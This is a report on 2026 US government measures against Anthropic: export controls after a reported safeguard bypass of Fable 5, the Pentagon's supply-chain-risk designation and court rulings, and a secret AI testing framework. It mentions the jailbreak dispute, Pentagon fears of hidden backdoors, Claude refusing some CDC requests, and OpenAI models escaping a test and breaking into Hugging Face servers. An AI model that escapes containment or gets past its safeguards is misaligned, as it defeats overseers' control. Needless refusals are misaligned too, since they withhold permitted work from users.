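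In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally reached software that people use over the internet. Mayer Brown also read the bill, which was still pending at the end of June, as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it was claiming. That inference is reasonable but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law. The advisory opinions are better evidence, because Commerce wrote them and companies relied on them for years.

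Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quoted a post by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, who thought the letter so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic shut down a service that the order did not cover. The company understandably did not test this on a Friday night, because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and officials had already made clear by telephone that they wanted the models withdrawn.

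Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing the day before the letter became public. After reading it, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view looks more accurate on the question of remote use.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then co-chair of the President's science council, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in posts on X that weekend. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with the bypass, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Miami Herald. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".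 An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the model withdrawn, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

Anthropic responded the same night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company called the bypass narrow and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

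After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model Anthropic tried could write that code too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

Some outsiders sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Moussouris's opinion deserves more weight than the signatures, because most of the signatories had presumably not seen the report.

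Anthropic's tests are good evidence that these particular flaws gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they don't fully answer the government's worry. Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to the abilities of Mythos, which GPT-5.5 lacks, and an official might reasonably fear that a trick that worked on an easy task would soon work on a hard one. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had only got the model to answer requests within that margin. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

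According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This account comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI, but if it accurately describes the researchers' view of the original safeguards, it seriously undermines the order.

The disagreement over whether the company "refused" may be partly about words. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was simple and did not reveal a flaw in its safety systems. People could call that a refusal or an explanation, depending on whether they thought the danger was obvious or imaginary. A dated record of what officials asked for and what evidence they supplied would clear up most of the disagreement without revealing how the bypass worked.

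Concerns other than the bypass may also have contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan relayed a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

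This history fits the letter better than the bypass does. Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence, which concerns who has a model, and did not mention cybersecurity or safeguards. The history would also explain why he restricted Mythos 5, whose users did not need to bypass Fable 5's protections. Some critics suspected a third motive, revenge for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. The official explanation gave too little detail for outsiders to tell how much each reason mattered.

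### What Anthropic could have done about the order

The letter gave Anthropic the option of applying for a licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic would file through the Bureau of Industry and Security's online portal and cite the letter. The bureau would then handle the request under the rules in its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, and the State, Defense and Energy departments would review it. This system suits a manufacturer shipping equipment to a named customer. It could perhaps have worked for Anthropic's foreign employees or for a list of Glasswing partners, but a company can't file a separate application for each of a product's hundreds of millions of users.

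Anthropic could also have tried an administrative appeal. Part 756 of the regulations generally lets anyone directly harmed by an administrative action appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, normally within 45 days. Kessler, the Under Secretary, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his boss, and he later defended the order before Congress.

*Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts Commerce's export-control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce does not have to give notice of a new control and invite comments. The exemption also covers sections 701 to 706 of Title 5, which let a judge strike down a decision as arbitrary. So a court could not overturn the June order under the Act simply because the evidence was weak or Commerce had treated similar models differently.

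The previous export statute contained a similar exclusion, which ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, described as making licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". Congress wanted officials to act quickly on foreign policy and defence, about which judges know little. That reasoning is easier to accept for a shipment of machine tools than for an order that switches off a service for the American public.

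One of the two exceptions in Section 4821 concerns civil penalties. A company could apparently get a formal hearing by defying an order and waiting for Commerce to fine it, but it would risk criminal prosecution.

Courts could probably still hear two kinds of claim. The first is that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts sometimes consider this even where ordinary review is unavailable, but they require a clear violation. The natural argument would be that remote use is not an export. The second kind is constitutional. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, even though the statute put the dismissal itself beyond ordinary review, because Congress had not clearly barred them. Anthropic could have argued that it was denied due process or that the order restricted speech. Bullock pointed out that courts have treated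 published computer code as protected speech. The government would presumably answer that the order restricted what a tool does, not speech.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, was the first to test some of these arguments. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the 2018 act. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion wanted a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The government could then argue that there was nothing left to decide, while Legion could reply that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic negotiated, with its models offline and a stock-market listing in preparation.

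### What the government explained, and to whom

| Date | Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Anthropic, by telephone | The models were a "national security threat" |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic, by letter | Two legal provisions and a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| 13–14 June | The public, in posts by Sacks | A partner had found a serious bypass and Amodei had refused to act |
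| From 15 June | Anthropic, in meetings | Specific security issues |
| 26 June | Anthropic, by letter | Safeguards were now good enough for selected partners to have Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Anthropic, by letter | The risk of diversion no longer required a licence, and Anthropic had made three commitments |
| 30 June | The public, in a post by Lutnick | Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and withdrawn the controls |
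| July | A House committee, from Kessler | The order rested on the government's own evaluation |

Anthropic learned more about the order than anyone else, but mostly after it had switched the models off. The public heard about the bypass from Sacks, who held an advisory post, while the Commerce Department declined to comment. An unnamed official came closest to stating a threshold. The official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. No one has published what the "Mythos level" is or how officials would measure it.

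Lutnick's letter of 26 June calls both Anthropic models "Covered Models". This label is for the purposes of the letter and doesn't show that the NSA had found them to be covered frontier models under Trump's order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's conclusion that the safeguards were adequate, but reports that it was unclear how the original concerns had been dealt with. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

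Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the three commitments in the withdrawal letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define either condition or promise the company notice or a hearing beforehand. It would also be difficult for Anthropic to prove that it had kept a commitment as general as working on standards.

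On the same day, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier would also cause Fable 5 to turn away more harmless coding requests and pass them to an older model. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Customers therefore had a fairly detailed account of the changes, but could not tell which ones the government had demanded and which the company had volunteered.

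When Kessler testified, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about Jassy's conversation with the White House, and he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call". He said the order came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were CAISI's job. This is hard to reconcile with the timetable. If officials evaluated the bypass, they had roughly a day to do it between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. If they did the evaluation earlier, when the government was testing Fable 5 before its release, they would need to explain why they let the release go ahead. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary process in Trump's order.

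Four House members, two from each party, had asked about most of this in a letter of 18 June, while the models were still offline. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. It contains twelve questions, including what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, who had done the technical evaluation, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. The members suggested a classified meeting if necessary.

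In the August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the five senators raised several of the same points again and added one about the settlement. They asked what legal authority officials rely on when asking a company to change a model under threat of export controls, and how the government records such requests. Asked a month later whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked."

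## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

The Pentagon's label applies to Anthropic as a company, not to one model. It is relevant here because Anthropic challenged it in court, which it did not do with the Commerce Department's June order, so the government had to file its reasons and defend them before judges. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of those reasons. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

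### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

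In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

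Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having any such say, and in January he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, since it would have treated the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

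The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

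Civilian agencies had started cutting off Claude on the day of the posts. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that it did, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

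### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth invoked two laws. Congress passed section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code in 2010, out of concern that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the executive branch.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
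|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Defense Secretary | The head of an executive agency |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, extract data from or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement officials and, under Pentagon rules, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
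| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | Not required beforehand | Required beforehand, with 30 days to reply, unless the need is urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Required, including a discussion of less intrusive measures | The same |
| Limits on disclosure | The Secretary may withhold the reasons, which also rules out bid protests | The agency may withhold reasons on security grounds, and may show classified evidence to the judges alone |
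| Where to sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

The 2010 law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier only from certain sensitive computer systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops. It gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over a contractor's unrelated business. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic.

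To withhold his reasons under the 2010 law, the Secretary must find in writing that disclosing them would be a greater risk to national security than withholding them. The government presented no evidence that sensitive information had stopped it from explaining itself to Anthropic. Yet the letter Anthropic received on 4 March only repeated the findings the law requires, without the facts behind them. The Pentagon claimed urgency to skip advance notice under the 2018 law. It sent its supporting materials on 19 March, ten days after Anthropic sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

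### What the lawsuits made public

Before the lawsuits, the government's public explanation came from posts by Trump and Hegseth. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "duplicity". The litigation disclosed a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Lin found that the memo contained the government's entire rationale.

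Michael wrote that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto" over the military. He also gave technical reasons, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The rest of the memo was about trust. He wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat as Anthropic insisted on its terms, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

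Michael explained some of these complaints in later declarations to the court:

- He had written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. This referred to a meeting in December at which, by his account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions.
- The questioning about an operation was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Media reports in the Washington case identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

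Government lawyers also cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had refused some requests. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

Michael stopped making his most alarming claim within the first month of litigation. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change, and the company can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. By 24 March Michael wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier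 than any other black-box model.

Anthropic could have corrected this mistake in a short letter if the Pentagon had shown it the memo before acting. Sharing the memo would have revealed no secrets, because the government later filed the whole administrative record on the public docket in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the Washington docket, which runs to 26 August, lists no sealed filings. The government has not named the executive, and the California record does not show which less intrusive measures officials considered, if any. Michael also mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government has not claimed that it found any.

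### The case for the label and the case against it

Without the shut-off claim, the government's argument depended on the military's need to trust Anthropic's updates. Even a model's developer can't fully explain how it works, so a buyer's tests could miss something that the developer had hidden. The military needs new versions regularly, so it must rely on the developer's good faith each time. Anthropic had strong moral views about how the military should use Claude, and the government feared the company might secretly train those views into the next version.

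The technical part of this argument is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. Anthropic stood out because it had asked for limits and defended them in public. A company planning to sabotage its customer would have little reason to announce its objections beforehand. The Pentagon could also have refused any new version it distrusted, or bought from someone else. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor inside other companies' products. This concern is more specific, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

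Anthropic argued that the designation was punishment for its public statements, and that it had no chance to respond first. Its best evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Michael attached new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies also later sought Anthropic's help with its Mythos model. The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused an essential contract term. The government's lawyers added that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating if the dispute had been about speech.

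### The rulings in California

Lin temporarily blocked all the measures on 26 March. Breaking Defense quoted her view that the stated reasons appeared "pretextual" and that the real motive was "unlawful retaliation". Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In her final ruling in August, Lin ruled against the government on almost every claim. On free speech, she asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and whether the government would have taken the same steps without them. Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons, and Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government had also told the court that it feared secret tampering "regardless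 of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the contract term. This weakened the claim that the refusal alone had caused them.

On due process, Lin applied a rule for cases where the government both damages someone's reputation and takes away a legal right, in this case the right to be considered for federal work. She held that unless there is a real emergency, officials must give notice, disclose the unclassified material they rely on and allow a written reply before they act. She drew on earlier rulings about other security labels.

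Lin also found that the designation violated the 2010 law. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hidden code, which would not include an openly stated contract position. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's own rules required one from the under secretary for intelligence. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

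Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin set aside the designation and decided to issue a permanent injunction, again leaving the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit heard only the challenge under the 2018 law. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it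 "a fundamental black box".

Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. They disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the word "manipulate". The company argued that the word implied bad intent because it ended a list that began with sabotage. The majority took it to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They read "deny" as declining to allow. On these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it to deny a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

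They also responded to the evidence about installed models, writing that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On less intrusive measures, they accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and expensive inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority found that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. Anthropic received the supporting materials on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth declined to reconsider on 3 June. The majority reasoned that because this challenge had failed, the company could not show that an earlier one would have helped. That is hard to accept because Hegseth had announced on 27 February, before the formal process began, that his decision was "final". An official who has said so in public is less likely to change his mind than one who has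 not yet decided. Lin declined to assume that the errors under the 2010 law were also harmless, because she thought Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. This conflicts with Lin's finding, but the two courts reviewed somewhat different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's posts together with the formal designation, and the posts contain much of the clearest evidence of a wish to punish. The petition in Washington concerned the formal exclusion under the 2018 law.

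The courts disagree less about what counts as a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the 2010 law. The same facts can therefore make a company a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern is well founded, because every developer of a frontier model trains it to behave in certain ways, and most attach conditions to its use. The majority's reading of the definition covers most of these developers. Their main remaining protection is that the government must find that excluding a company is necessary and that no milder measure would suffice, but the majority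 did not require much evidence for either finding.

### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

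The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, until the Washington judges ruled.

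For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

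## The unclassified testing framework that the White House has not published

Anthropic learned the Pentagon's reasons by suing over them. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that asked for the framework in August, has also sued, but it has to rely on FOIA because no designation has harmed it directly. The dispute depends on the difference between the classified benchmark and threshold, which measure what a model can do, and the framework, which governs how developers and the government deal with each other.

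The distinction makes sense because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn from them which attacks the NSA worries about. Knowing which office receives a model, or how long the office keeps it, would not help either of them much.

### What the White House disclosed in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. The Next Web quoted an official as saying it was "complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps had begun. The official did not dispute that the document was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was engaging with "many more" industry partners.

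Officials reviewed the finished text with company staff the next day. Forlini named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies involved, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also named Nvidia. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from people briefed on these meetings. They were the source for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which reported the loose definition of a covered model. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects press reports that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and that the developer's own employees would have restricted access to the model during the 30 days. A company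 planning a launch would want to know how restricted that access would be, because engineers often keep fixing a model until its release. Axios also reported an explicit statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release.

The Daily Signal reported two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document was still evolving. The second defence is weak because agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them, as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre is doing with its guidance on evaluation methods. It is also hard to reconcile with the announcement that the framework was complete.

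### Pressure from outside groups and Congress

In September, 28 organisations sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. Most of the others are consumer, civil-rights or open-government groups, so the coalition is broad but not evenly balanced.

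The groups accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they insisted that it disclose the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", which it could do in a redacted text. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules for frontier AI. This is probably their most practical point, because legislators could otherwise duplicate or contradict a system that companies already use.

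*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators followed in October with a letter about industry's influence on the framework. Publishing the final text would not fully answer them, because they would also need the draft and the comments on it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what those companies had changed.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

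Protect Democracy sent its request to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group is not seeking the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July.

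FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request, and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would take longer than 20 days because of "limited resources". Commerce and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline, and OSTP asked Protect Democracy to resubmit the request by another route. On 1 September Protect Democracy (2026) sued and asked the judge to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September.

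Courts rarely grant such orders in FOIA cases, but have done so when records would otherwise arrive too late to inform an important public debate. Protect Democracy's best argument was that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so the government could apply its rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists supporting declarations from five outsiders. One was Josh Becker, a state senator in California, where legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

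The group also cited a July break-in, in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and got into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, their own analysis. But none of the three organisations could tell whether the government's review would look for this kind of behaviour. Part of the answer may be in the classified benchmark, which Protect Democracy had not requested, but the framework could at least show whether the review covers anything besides hacking skill.

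A third argument concerned a law that protects companies from liability when they share cybersecurity information. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and an official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. This was a good reason to expedite the records on the clearinghouse, but it had little to do with the framework.

OSTP released 132 pages in mid-September, but redactions covered nearly everything, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

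On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD refused the request on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies, despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal did not necessarily breach that agreement. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, had told Marcus that she expected a deal on a production schedule, and an agency can meet a schedule by explaining why it is withholding everything.

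The answer came 84 days after the original request, which is quick for FOIA. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days in fiscal year 2025. Few people who want a government record can afford to sue for it within a month.

### How FOIA works, and which White House offices it covers

FOIA lists nine exemptions, and judges decide for themselves whether one applies. They read the exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify its refusal, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. Since 2016, an agency can withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it or if another law forbids the release.

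A requester struggles to argue about a document it can't see. Agencies therefore give the court a "Vaughn index", named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld record and lists the exemptions that apply to it. In its August letters, Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to say how much of each document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. The answers would help a judge decide whether any part could be released separately.

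Courts have held that FOIA does not cover the President's immediate staff or White House bodies that only advise and assist him. OSTP has long had FOIA regulations. ONCD, which Congress created in 2021, proposed its own in March 2026, and its general counsel reports annually on how it handles requests (most recently Celestino, 2026, *2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report*). ONCD would therefore have trouble claiming to be exempt from FOIA, and it processed Protect Democracy's request like any other agency. But ONCD's *FOIA and Legal* explains that ONCD does not handle requests for the White House Office, a separate unit that includes the President's closest aides. If only that office had a copy of a record, Protect Democracy could not use FOIA to get it.

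### Do the claimed exemptions hold up?

ONCD relied on four exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. Exemption 5 protects internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as policy deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny set out how ONCD applied these exemptions to its 30 records.

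| Records | Dates | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

In May 2026, the U.S. government also defended withholding all of a different memorandum under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, the same combination that ONCD applied to the framework (*Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law*, 2026).

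#### The framework

Judges usually give weight to officials' predictions of harm to national security, so Exemption 1 is the government's safest legal basis for withholding the framework. The unnamed official's remark that the framework was unclassified may not help Protect Democracy much, because the federal appeals court in Washington lets a requester use an earlier disclosure to defeat Exemption 1 only if it was official and specific.

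The meeting with companies on 4 August is a bigger problem for ONCD. If company staff without security clearances read the whole text, officials were not treating it as classified at the time. If officials showed them a version without the secret passages, that version is a separable part of the document, and ONCD maintains that no such part exists. ONCD could resolve this by showing that everyone who read the document had a clearance, or that an official properly classified it later, though it would then have to explain why a text that several companies had already read needed protection.

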